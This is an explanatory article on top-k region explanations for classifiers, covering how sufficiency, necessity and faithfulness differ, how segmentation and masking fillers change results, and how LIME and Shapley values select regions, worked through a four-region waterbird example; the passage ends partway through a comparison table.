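# Top-k region explanations for classifiers: how to make them, how to choose k, and where they mislead

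## What a top-k region explanation shows and what it may claim

A top-k region explanation accounts for a single prediction of a classifier by marking a small number, k, of parts of the input and leaving the rest unmarked or hidden. The parts might be five patches of a photograph or three phrases in a product review. People usually use these explanations to judge whether a prediction rests on sensible evidence before they act on it or deploy the classifier.

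A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "waterbird" or "land bird". It computes a number for every class and predicts the class with the highest one. The class score is the number for the class being explained. A region is a part of the input that the explanation treats as one unit, such as a square patch, a span of text, or a superpixel (a connected group of similar neighbouring pixels produced by a segmentation algorithm). To learn what a region contributes, one can mask it by replacing it with a filler, such as grey or a blur, and run the classifier again. A method uses many such runs, or the classifier's gradients (how fast the class score changes as the pixels change), to compute an attribution score for each region, which is meant to express that region's contribution to the class score. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) note in *Probabilistic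 Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* that the last step is commonly to keep the k highest-scoring features and drop the rest.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the method that made the format popular. In one of its examples, Google's Inception network scored a photograph 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". A photograph has a separate top-k explanation for each class, so the paper shows one picture for each of these three, with k set to 10, the selected superpixels visible and everything else greyed out. The guitar was acoustic, and the picture for "electric guitar" included its fretboard, which suggests how the mistake came about.

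In the text case, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the explanation marked the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the class "Atheism", so the classifier had learned a shortcut from the way the dataset was assembled.

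A full heatmap colours every superpixel or word by its attribution score. A top-k explanation shows only k of them and omits the sizes of their scores, so a region that narrowly missed the cut looks the same as one that contributed nothing. It usually also omits regions that count against the class. Ribeiro and colleagues accept this loss because readers cannot be expected to make sense of hundreds or thousands of weighted features, even when they can inspect every weight.

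Both formats also leave out how the marked parts interact. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example in which the top words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". The match between "Rodney" in the claim and "Rodney" in the evidence supports the verdict, but a list of single words cannot show that match.

### Four claims behind one picture

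Give a reader a photograph with two marked regions and no caption, and the reader can take it in at least four ways:

1. *Ranking*: these regions received the highest attribution scores under a particular method.
2. *Sufficiency*: these regions are enough, and the prediction survives when everything else is masked.
3. *Necessity*: the prediction fails when these regions are masked.
4. *Looking*: this is where the model "looked".

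The ranking claim is the easiest to check, because anyone with the classifier and the method can recompute the scores. It is also the weakest, because it reports only the output of a procedure, not what that output means for the classifier's behaviour. Shapley values, for example, are a popular kind of attribution score that averages what a feature adds across many combinations of the other features. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) quotes a complaint that no standard procedure turns these values into a statement about a model's behaviour, so developers rely on their own idea of what the values represent. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2024) makes the same complaint about large gradients.

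Sufficiency is tested by masking everything outside the marked regions and reading the class score, and necessity by masking only the marked regions. Both tests need a filler for the masked areas and a threshold for the score. Changing either can change the result, but once both are fixed, a claim of sufficiency or necessity is either true or false.

No such operation tests whether a classifier "looked" at a region. The word comes from human vision, where an eye-tracker can record the direction of a gaze. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) first describes a saliency map (a heatmap over an image) as a summary of where the classifier "looks", in quotation marks. It then replaces this description with two definitions that can be computed: the smallest region that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest region whose removal prevents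 one. These are the sufficiency and necessity claims, with the added requirement that the region be as small as possible.

An experiment by Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, shows how wrong the looser wording can be. They trained an image network with a band of weights fixed at zero, so that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, 24% of its area, could not affect the output. The network's top prediction was still correct for 66.5% of test images, against 71.5% for a version without the block. They then gave it images with two animals of the same class, one of them mostly inside the blocked strip, and ran eight methods of the CAM family, which build a heatmap from the network's internal activation maps.

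Seven of the eight methods highlighted the strip. On the first of two image sets, the norm of the heatmap inside the strip averaged about 23% of the whole heatmap's norm for Grad-CAM, the best-known method, and about 52% for EigenCAM. (The norm is the square root of the summed squares, so these are not shares of area.) Most of these methods highlight the strip because they give each activation map one weight for the entire image, whether or not later layers use all of the map. HiResCAM, which weights each position separately, left the strip blank, but it also left much of the area above it blank, for a total of 61% of the image.

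The network's convolutional layers processed the pixels in the strip and produced activations there, but its class scores did not depend on those pixels at all. Saying that the network "looked at" the strip is therefore true of the early layers but false of the output, and a reader who sees a highlighted patch will almost certainly take it as a statement about the output. The blocked strip is unusual because it lets us prove that certain pixels had no effect on the scores. For an ordinary network, the only way to settle whether it looked at a region is to restate the question as a claim about the effect of masking that region.

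### A worked example with four regions

An invented classifier makes the differences easy to compute. It labels a photo "waterbird", and the photo has four regions: the bird's head H, its wing W, a lake L and a branch B. The class score depends on which regions are visible:

- add 0.60 if the head or the wing is visible (both together still add only 0.60);
- add 0.25 if the lake is visible;
- subtract 0.15 if the branch is visible.

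The blank image scores 0 and the full image 0.60 + 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.70. These numbers are scores, not probabilities, and one of them is negative. With four regions there are only sixteen possible sets of visible regions:

| Visible, apart from the branch | Branch masked | Branch visible |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | −0.15 |
| L | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| H | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| W | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| H, W | 0.60 | 0.45 |
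| H, L | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| W, L | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| H, W, L | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Which two regions matter most?

The ranking claim depends on the scoring rule, since different rules give different orders. If a region's attribution score is the class score when only that region is visible, the head (H) and wing (W) get 0.60 each, the lake 0.25, and the branch −0.15, so the top two regions are {H, W}.

If a sufficient set must keep at least 90% of the full score, the threshold is 0.63. Head and wing together score 0.60, so they fail. The only pairs that pass are {H, L} and {W, L}, which both score 0.85. Each is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that removing any region makes it insufficient. The photo therefore has two correct answers, and a picture that shows one of them doesn't reveal that the other exists.

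For necessity, suppose that masking must push the score below 0.35, half of its full value. Masking any single region is not enough. Masking the head leaves 0.70 because the wing is still visible, and masking the wing leaves 0.70 because the head is. Masking the lake leaves 0.45, and masking the branch raises the score to 0.85. The only pair that works is {H, W}, which leaves 0.10.

So "the two most important regions" are the head and wing if the question is which pair's removal changes the prediction, and the lake plus either part of the bird if the question is which pair is enough to preserve it. The ranking matches the first answer here only because of the scoring rule that happened to be used.

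### Sufficiency and necessity

Watson and colleagues explain that, in logic, x is sufficient for y if x implies y, and necessary for y if y implies x, so x is necessary for y exactly when y is sufficient for x. This symmetry breaks down when we ask about causes, as we do when we mask a region to find out what the score would have been without it.

"Necessary" is easy to misread when it describes a set. The set {H, W} is necessary in the sense that masking all of it destroys the prediction, but neither region is necessary by itself. The prediction requires at least one of the two, and most people would take the caption "the head and the wing are necessary" to mean that it requires both.

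Watson and colleagues define sufficiency and necessity as probabilities over inputs drawn at random from a chosen distribution. The probability of sufficiency of a condition is how often the outcome occurs when the condition holds, and the probability of necessity is how often the condition holds when the outcome occurs. They liken the pair to precision and recall. In the waterbird example, suppose all sixteen visible sets are equally likely and the outcome is a score of at least 0.63. Six sets reach that score. "Head and lake both visible" holds in four sets, all of which reach it, so its probability of sufficiency is 1 and its probability of necessity is 4/6, or 2/3. "Lake visible" holds in eight sets, including all six that reach the score, so its probability of sufficiency is 6/8, or 3/4, and its probability of necessity is 1.

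That last figure is consistent with the finding that no single region is necessary, because the two use different thresholds. Without the lake the score cannot exceed 0.60, so the lake is necessary for a score of 0.63 but not for keeping the score above 0.35. A claim of necessity or sufficiency is incomplete without its threshold. Lowering the sufficiency threshold from 90% of the full score (0.63) to 85% (0.595), for example, would make the head sufficient on its own.

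Real classifiers show how much room this leaves. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found a small set of pixels that was enough for a standard network to answer "wash basin" when everything else was masked. The network's confidence in the full image was 0.6. In the sufficient set it was 0.04. The set passes if the test is that "wash basin" remains the top class, and it fails almost any test that looks at the score. They therefore let the user demand a given fraction of the original confidence, as the 90% rule above does. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that work by deleting features, writes the underlying search as

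$$\min_S |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad u(S) \ge t,$$

where $u(S)$ is the prediction with only the features in $S$ present and $t$ is the lowest acceptable score.

Bharti and colleagues choose a different criterion. In their definition, with plain difference as the measure of distance, a set $S$ is sufficient if the score it yields is close to the original,

$$|f(x) - f_S(x)| \le \varepsilon,$$

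and necessary if the score without it is close to the baseline that the classifier gives when everything is masked,

$$|f_{\bar S}(x) - f_\emptyset(x)| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of regions outside $S$, and $f_S$ is the score averaged over many possible fillers (with one fixed filler, it is the masked score). A set is insufficient if its score is too far above or below the full score. With $\varepsilon = 0.07$, the pair {H, L} is no longer sufficient, since its score of 0.85 is 0.15 above the full score. The smallest sufficient sets are {H, L, B} and {W, L, B}, at exactly 0.70. Both include the branch, although it counts against the class. The branch helps explain why the score is 0.70, but it is an odd thing to include when explaining what supports "waterbird". In the wash basin example, a selection that was both sufficient and necessary scored 0.757, above the full image.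 Kelly and Chockler had to add pixels that lowered the confidence to get back to 0.6, by which point they were showing 82% of the picture.

A set of regions can be sufficient for a label without being necessary, because regions outside it may carry the same evidence. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski et al., 2026) criticizes gradient methods on these grounds, since a pixel can have a large attribution score even when the image encodes the same information elsewhere. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a picture of two dogs with the label "dog". Showing either dog may be enough to keep the label, so hiding only one may not remove it.

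Dabkowski and Gal found a similar result in a photograph of seals. The smallest sufficient region was tiny and showed part of one seal's face with its whiskers. The classifier gave it over 90% for "seal", though they said even a person would struggle to recognise it. The smallest destroying region was much larger because it had to remove the evidence for all the seals.

A classifier is monotonic if revealing more regions never undoes a prediction. Kelly and Chockler prove that, for such a classifier, every sufficient set shares at least one region with every necessary set. If the two sets had no region in common, masking the necessary set would leave the whole sufficient set visible, perhaps along with other regions. The prediction would then survive, so the masked set would not be necessary. Bharti and colleagues prove a version for sets that stay sufficient, or stay necessary, whatever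 regions are added to them. In the waterbird example, {H, L} shares the head with {H, W}, and {W, L} shares the wing with it.

However, image classifiers are not monotonic, so adding pixels to a sufficient set can change the prediction. Kelly and Chockler took a set of pixels sufficient for "ladybug" and added a few more from the same photograph (10 according to one passage, 20 according to another), which changed the prediction to "eft", a young newt. The full image was again classified as "ladybug". Jin and colleagues report a LIME selection that preserved the prediction "loggerhead sea turtle" until they revealed three more features, which changed it to "coral reef". A sufficiency test with everything else masked therefore shows only that the classifier makes the prediction for that particular composite image. The same regions may not preserve the prediction when more of the original image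 is visible.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the classifier's output depends on, and plausible to the degree that it looks reasonable to a person. This distinction is standard in natural language processing, where Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that conflating the two is dangerous. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful. Researchers often measure plausibility by how closely the words marked by the explanation match those marked by human annotators.

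An explanation that looks right to people can differ from one that describes the classifier correctly. An annotator who outlines the head and the wing is drawing on what people know about birds, and has no access to the classifier. In the waterbird example, that outline is an excellent answer to "what makes this a waterbird?", but it is not a sufficient set at the 90% threshold. The correct answer, {H, L}, includes a stretch of water. A reader who dislikes it may conclude that the explanation method has failed, when the method has accurately shown that the classifier uses the background as evidence. "Posting", "Host" and "Re" look just as implausible, but they were useful because they showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on words unrelated to the topic.

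An explanation that sounds right but doesn't reflect how the model made its prediction is more worrying than the reverse. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system with a separate component that explains each prediction and was trained on explanations written by people. Its explanations will tend to sound right because it was trained to produce plausible ones, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the prediction was made. A region method that always marked the main object in a photograph would satisfy most viewers but have the same defect.

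Measurements support this separation. Sun compared three forms of text highlight: single words, pairs of words, and pairs of longer spans. The span pairs did best on most properties, but agreement with human annotations traded off against comprehensiveness, which measures how far the model's confidence falls when the highlighted text is removed. Comprehensiveness tests only the necessity claim. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, as Sun points out, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy that captures one kind of dependence. The pair {H, W} would do well on comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the waterbird score from 0.70 to 0.10, but it would still fall short of the 0.63 that sufficiency requires.

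## Dividing the input into regions and masking them

The waterbird photo came with its four regions already drawn. For a real photo, someone has to decide how to divide the pixels into regions and what to replace each masked region with. Most people use the software's defaults for both, although either choice can change which regions the explanation shows.

Single pixels make poor regions. Pihlgren and Främling (2024) note in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* that the information in an image lies mostly in relationships between many pixels, so masking one pixel hardly changes the prediction. Larger regions solve that problem, but the explanation then can't pick out anything smaller than a region. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) argue in *MorphoSHAP* that the explanation depends on how the image is divided.

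For the waterbird classifier, a single region containing the whole bird would be necessary by itself at the 0.35 threshold. When the head and wing are separate regions, neither is necessary by itself, even though the classifier is the same. Similarly, if an object is cut into twenty pieces and any one of them is enough for the classifier, masking one piece at a time would suggest that none of them matters.

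A region can also merge things that ought to be separate. If the division joins the head to the lake, that region is sufficient at the 90% threshold. A reader will see a bird's head with water around it and credit the head, which is not sufficient on its own. Similarly, if a segment joins a dog to the road behind it, a high score doesn't show whether the classifier used the dog or the road.

### Grids, superpixels, segments and words

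A fixed grid cuts the image into equal rectangles. It takes almost no computation, and all the regions have the same area, which makes explanations of different images easy to compare. But the grid lines don't follow the edges of objects, so one cell may hold an ear, some grass and part of a fence.

Superpixel algorithms group pixels by colour and position. LIME's default is quickshift. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) explains that quickshift treats every pixel as a point in a space with three dimensions for colour and two for position. Each point moves to a nearby point where the space is denser, that is, where more pixels of similar colour lie close by. Pixels that reach the same density peak form one region. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) notes that quickshift gives the user no direct control over the number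 or size of the regions.

SLIC, the other common choice, does give that control. For an image of $N$ pixels and $n$ desired regions, it places $n$ centres on a regular grid, $S = \sqrt{N/n}$ pixels apart. (For a 224 × 224 image and 49 regions, $S$ is 32.) It shifts each centre slightly so that it doesn't sit on an edge, then assigns every pixel to the nearest centre in its neighbourhood, using the distance

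$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2},$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ the distance in the image and $m$ a weight chosen by the user. Each centre then moves to the average colour and position of its pixels, and the assignment repeats until the centres settle. A large $m$ gives compact, nearly square regions, and a small one gives ragged regions that follow colour edges.

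Neither algorithm has any information about objects. A brown dog on a brown road can end up in the same superpixel as the road, while a black-and-white cow is split into many superpixels.

Segmentation models trained on large image collections are meant to fix this. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) uses one of them, Segment Anything (SAM), in a version of LIME called DSEG-LIME. DSEG-LIME prompts SAM with a grid of 32 points per side, which yields many overlapping segments, such as a car and its doors. It discards segments under 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, with parts below wholes. By default it uses only the wholes, and it assigns uncovered pixels to the nearest segment. For more detail, a user can run a second round that splits the highest-scoring wholes into their parts.

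In Knab and colleagues' main experiment, DSEG-LIME took about 1.8 times as long as LIME with SLIC and about as long as LIME with quickshift. When DSEG-LIME treats a dog as a single region, the explanation can't show whether the classifier relied on the face or the collar. The size limit of 500 pixels, a square of about 22 × 22, can also merge a small watermark into a neighbouring region. Knab and colleagues warn that conventional algorithms may do better when recognising an image's meaningful parts takes specialist knowledge.

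Text can be divided into words, phrases or sentences. LIME's text version treats each unique word as one region, so masking a word removes all its occurrences. In a review that calls a hotel "not bad" and its bathroom "not clean", the first "not" makes the review more positive and the second makes it more negative, but they share one score. Using phrases would keep "not bad" together, but this requires a rule for where a phrase ends. Sentences are the easiest to read but the least precise, because the decisive word may be one of thirty in the sentence.

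### Why k needs the number and area of the regions

The five most important regions can cover very different shares of an image, depending on how it is divided. Five patches cover about 10% of the image in a 7 × 7 grid of equal patches, but five segments cover a third of it when there are 15 equal segments.

When regions differ in size, even k and the number of regions together don't determine the area. It has to come from the selected regions themselves:

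$$\text{area shown} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} |R_i|,$$

where $S$ is now the set of selected regions, $|R_i|$ the number of pixels in region $i$ and $N$ the number in the image. One segment of sky may cover 40% of a photo, four times as much as five patches of the grid.

Region size affects faithfulness as well as appearance. A larger selected area is more likely to contain what the classifier uses, so at equal k a coarse division has an advantage in tests of both sufficiency and necessity. Comparing at equal area is fairer but not always possible. With 15 equal segments, one covers 7% of the image and two cover 13%, so no selection matches the 10% covered by the five patches.

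### Comparisons of segmentation methods

Schallner and colleagues made an early comparison of segmentation algorithms for LIME, using microscope images of blood cells. They trained a network to detect malaria and took 85 infected cells that it classified correctly. For each cell, they compared LIME's top region with the area people had marked as the sign of infection, using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Default quickshift averaged 0.52, while tuned quickshift reached 0.89, the Felzenszwalb algorithm 0.86, SLIC 0.96 and compact watershed 0.98. However, they had tuned the algorithms to maximise this coefficient, and agreement with a human outline measures plausibility, not faithfulness. They also doubted that compact watershed would win on images with large, uneven features, because it makes small, even regions.

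Pihlgren and Främling tested faithfulness more directly, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. They compared a 7 × 7 grid with SLIC started from 49 centres, which gave about the same number of regions. For each explanation, they hid pixels in order of importance, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and took the difference between the average class scores of the two runs. A larger difference means a more faithful explanation. With one score per region and the same smoothing of the mask edges, four scoring rules (including those of LIME and SHAP) gave differences of 14.6% to 15.8% on the grid and 17.1% to 18.0% on SLIC. Switching from the grid to SLIC raised the result by 2.2 to 2.9 points under every rule, while changing the rule within either division moved it by at most 1.2 points.

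Knab and colleagues also matched the number of regions, at about 21 per image. They used 100 selected ImageNet photos, showed at most three segments for each, and tested both necessity and sufficiency. These are their results for standard LIME on one network, EfficientNetB4:

| Segmentation | Removing the shown segments changed the prediction (of 100) | The shown segments alone preserved it (of 100) | Compactness (lower is smaller) | Average rating by viewers (1–5) |
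|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM (DSEG-LIME) | 72 | 77 | 0.17 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.15 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 0.12 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 0.12 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.12 | 2.59 |

SAM has a large lead in the necessity test, but in the sufficiency test it is level with SLIC and slightly behind watershed. The waterbird example suggests that SAM does well on necessity because masking a segment that holds the whole bird removes all the redundant evidence at once, while masking superpixels leaves a wing behind. SAM's explanations were also somewhat larger, which helps in both tests. On another network, ConvNeXt, SAM's necessity lead over SLIC shrank to 67 against 64. The ratings also measure plausibility, because the 87 people recruited online judged how well the explanations matched their intuition.

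Some of this reverses for scanned documents. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a classifier of invoices, budgets and forms, and compared superpixels with grids and with text boxes drawn by character-recognition software. They measured consistency by running LIME repeatedly on the same page and correlating the rankings. The average correlation was 0.43 for quickshift, 0.79 for SLIC, 0.93 for text boxes and 0.98 for a 4 × 4 grid. Part of the difference comes from the number of regions, because LIME needs fewer samples to produce stable rankings when there are fewer regions. Adding fine grids to the text boxes lowered the correlation to as little as 0.62.

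Many pages in this dataset carry an identification code that gives away the class, which a classifier can use as a shortcut. In a sample of 60 pages, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15. With SLIC, the code reached the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. A top-5 explanation built on SLIC would therefore have hidden the shortcut on the other 10, where the code's average rank was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues blame superpixels that merged the small code with the blank paper around it.

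Text boxes also did best in the test that restores regions to a masked page in order of importance. The area under the class-score curve was 0.76, against 0.37 for SLIC. But adding a single region for everything outside the boxes cut the area to 0.18, so some of the boxes' advantage may come from leaving the rest of the page out of the regions.

*Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) prefers Quickshift to SLIC because Quickshift's explanation covered more of the target object, though this was judged by eye. No segmentation method is best for every kind of input. SLIC is a reasonable default for photographs, and text boxes suit scanned pages. If the classifier may be relying on a small shortcut, the regions have to be small enough to isolate it.

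### What the classifier receives in place of a masked region

Masking never really removes anything, because an image classifier needs a value for every pixel. Most masking follows one formula:

$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot r.$$

Here $x$ is the image, $r$ is the filler, and $m$ is a mask that is 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where the filler replaces it. The symbol $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The class score depends on the filler as well as on which pixels it replaces.

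*Black* is the simplest filler. It puts a dark shape with sharp edges into the image. It also changes almost nothing where the region was already dark, so *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a white filler.

*Average colour* is a softer filler, but the term has at least three meanings: the average colour of the region itself (a common default in LIME), of the whole image, or of the training images. Filling a smooth patch of sky or water with its own average colour hardly changes it, so the patch can look unimportant even if the classifier depends on it.

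*Blur* removes fine detail but keeps the coarse colours and often the outline. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) blurred 2,000 entire images, and the classifier's average confidence in the original class was still 0.32.

*Inpainting* uses a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content, such as more grass where the dog was. Of the four, it comes closest to testing what the classifier would do if the object were not there. Medical researchers have used it to replace lesions with healthy-looking tissue, according to *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025).

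Agarwal and Nguyen measured how much evidence remains after masking. They masked the bird in 1,000 photographs and ran a classifier that had been right on 92.3% of the originals. It still named the correct class for 26.4% of the images with a blurred bird, 13.3% with a grey one, 8.9% with an inpainted one and 4.4% with one replaced by random noise. Noise removed the most evidence, but it looks nothing like a photograph.

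An unnatural image can lower the score for reasons unrelated to the missing content. In one example, a photo of a freight car scored 0.832 for its class. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered the score to 0.391, while greying out background superpixels and leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003. The classifier may have relied heavily on the background, or it may have failed because the image was unlike its training data. The score alone isn't enough to tell which, and the same confound affects faithfulness tests that use masking.

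In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found this trade-off across the existing fillers they tested. Fillers that removed more information also pushed images further from the classifier's training data. When they gave classifiers images made only of filler, the classifiers confidently predicted some class for most fillers. The blank waterbird image scores 0, but a blank image may not be neutral for a real classifier. Picard and colleagues propose a filler that drives the classifier's last internal layer to zero, which improves the trade-off but must be computed separately for each classifier.

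### How a filler can change the selection

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) used LIME to explain the prediction "band-aid" for a photograph, with eight fixed-colour fillers, including black and several kinds of average. None of the eight explanations ranked the band-aid first. It came first when they filled the masked regions with LaMa, a more recent inpainting model, and widened the masks slightly. They suggest two reasons why a fixed colour can fail: it may resemble the region it replaces, or the outline of the masked region may reveal what was there. The gradients also pointed to the band-aid, which supports the new ranking, though nobody has independent proof of what the network used.

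The quality of the inpainting model matters. Lindl and colleagues compared masked images with real ones using a standard distance between their features, where lower means more realistic. LaMa scored 6.7, while LIME's average-colour filler scored 30.5. DeepFill, the older model that Agarwal and Nguyen used, scored 56.5, worse than the average-colour filler.

A good inpainting model can also undo the masking. In another of their examples, the mask covered three rose hips but missed a thin rim at the edges, and LaMa rebuilt the rose hips from that rim. Widening the mask removed them. Picard and colleagues describe a harder problem, in which a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it. If the explanation method masks the snow, the inpainting model paints in new snow and restores the evidence that the mask removed.

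The same thing could happen to the waterbird. Suppose the filler for the lake looks enough like water that the classifier still adds 0.25. Then the head alone scores 0.85 instead of 0.60, which passes the 0.63 threshold, and the wing alone passes too. The minimal sufficient sets shrink from {H, L} and {W, L} to {H} and {W}, so the explanation omits the lake even though the classifier still uses it.

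Inpainting also works better for testing necessity than for testing sufficiency. A necessity test usually removes an object and continues the background over the gap, which is what inpainting models learn to do. In a sufficiency test, only a few regions remain, and the model has to generate the whole background from them. When Agarwal and Nguyen used DeepFill this way on photos of birds, it added feathers and beaks to the background. If the classifier may be relying on the background, a sensible check is to repeat the selection with a second, cruder filler and see whether the same regions are selected.

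### What to record

Anyone who wants to reproduce or compare a top-k explanation needs four facts about its preparation besides k itself:

- *The segmentation method and its settings.* "Superpixels" is not enough. The sonar study, for example, lists quickshift's kernel size (2), maximum distance (100) and ratio (0.1).
- *The number of regions.* This should be the number the algorithm produced for that image, which can differ from the number requested.
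- *The area shown*, as a percentage of the image, or of the words in a text.
- *The filler.* For an average colour, the record should say what the average covers; for a blur, its radius; for inpainting, the model and any widening of the mask.

A complete caption might read, "5 of 47 regions, 11% of the image; SLIC, 49 centres, m = 10; masked regions filled with the training-set average colour."

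## Scoring the regions and selecting k of them

Once the regions and the filler are fixed, two methods can produce a top-k explanation. Rank-and-cut gives each region an attribution score and keeps the k highest. Subset search tests whole sets of regions and looks for one that works well together. The two methods can select different regions on the waterbird photo, and the same can happen with real classifiers for the same reason.

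Let $V$ be the set of all $n$ regions and $v(S)$ the class score when only the regions in $S$ are visible.

### Masking one region at a time

The simplest attribution score is the drop in the class score when one region disappears:

$$v(V) - v(V \setminus \{i\}).$$

This method runs the classifier once on the full image and once per region. For the waterbird, it gives 0 for the head, 0 for the wing, 0.25 for the lake and −0.15 for the branch. Removing either the head or the wing doesn't change the classifier's score because the other remains, so the lake ranks first. A top-1 explanation would therefore show only water, which scores 0.25 by itself.

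With k = 2, the head and wing tie for second place at 0, and either one forms a sufficient pair with the lake. This is luck, because if the photo had a fifth region with no effect, such as a patch of sky, that region would also tie at 0 but would not complete a sufficient pair.

Revealing one region at a time on a blank image has the opposite weakness, because it double-counts the 0.60 that the head and wing share. Each rule measures a region in only one context, with either all the other regions visible or none of them.

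### Shapley values

Shapley values average over all the contexts in between. Imagine revealing the regions one by one in a random order and recording how much each adds when it appears. A region's Shapley value is its average addition over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq V \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what region $i$ adds to the set $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ come before $i$.

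Four regions can be added in 24 orders. The head adds 0.60 in the 12 orders where it comes before the wing and nothing in the other 12, so its average is 0.30. This average is its Shapley value. The wing's value is also 0.30. The lake always adds 0.25 and the branch always subtracts 0.15. The four values sum to 0.70, the difference between the scores of the full image and the blank one. Shapley values always sum to this difference.

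The top two are therefore {H, W}. That pair scores 0.60, which is below the 0.63 that sufficiency requires.

Dividing the credit also makes the ranking depend on how finely the segmentation cuts the bird. If the segmentation cut the bird into three interchangeable parts instead of two, each would get 0.20 and the lake would move into first place at 0.25, even though the classifier would be using the bird exactly as before.

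Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the class score of every possible set of regions, which takes 16 runs of the classifier for four regions and about 560 trillion for 49. In practice, software estimates the values from a sample of these sets. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes SHAP as a family of such estimators, and one of them, KernelSHAP, works within the framework of LIME.

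### LIME

LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour on masked versions of the input. The procedure of Ribeiro and colleagues has five steps:

1. Draw a random number of regions to keep visible, then draw that many regions at random. Repeat this to get, say, 5,000 masked inputs.
2. Run the classifier on each one and record the class score.
3. Give each masked input a weight, $\pi = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
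4. Select K regions with Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients and so pushes the weak ones to exactly zero. Relaxing the penalty lets regions enter the model one after another, and the selection stops at K.
5. Refit the coefficients of those K regions by weighted least squares, because the Lasso penalty has shrunk them.

The last step minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2,$$

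where $f(z)$ is the class score of a masked input, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which regions are visible, and $w$ holds the coefficients. Lasso is a shortcut here, since finding the best K regions for the linear model exactly would be intractable.

The standard LIME software for images uses a simpler method, which *What does LIME really see in images?* describes. It keeps each region visible with probability one half, fits all the coefficients at once by ridge regression (which shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero), and usually displays the five regions with the highest positive coefficients. With default settings, LIME therefore selects regions in a photo by plain rank-and-cut.

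The same paper proves that the coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows, but its bound is too large to give a practical sample size. The bound grows with the seventh power of the number of regions and contains a factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ is the width of the weighting. At the default width of 0.25, that factor alone is about $6 \times 10^{27}$.

The limit itself is more useful. When the weighting is so wide that all masked images count equally, the coefficient of region $j$ approaches

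$$\beta_j = 2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\bigr).$$

This is twice the difference between the average class score when region $j$ is visible and the average over all masked images. For the waterbird, the class score averages 0.50 over all sixteen masked images and 0.65 over those with the head visible, so the head gets 2 × 0.15 = 0.30. The wing also gets 0.30, the lake 0.25 and the branch −0.15.

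In this small example, these happen to equal the Shapley values. With three interchangeable bird parts, this limit would give each part 0.15, while the Shapley value would be 0.20.

The default weighting, which few users ever change, is narrower. An image with half its regions masked counts about half as much as the original, and one with three quarters masked counts about 14% as much. With these weights, the paper's general formula gives 0.19 for the head and the wing, 0.24 for the lake and −0.16 for the branch, so the lake now ranks first. As the width shrinks further, only the images with one region masked still matter, and the coefficients approach those from masking one region at a time. The choice of width can therefore change which region ranks first.

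A linear model of visible regions also cannot express some kinds of classifier behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". No region is responsible for the sepia tone, so no selection of regions can explain the prediction. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled scores and showing the result to the user.

### Why the k best regions need not form the best set of k

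Here are the scoring rules side by side, with the class score of the pair that each one selects (only that pair visible):

| Scoring rule | H | W | L | B | Top two | Class score of the pair |
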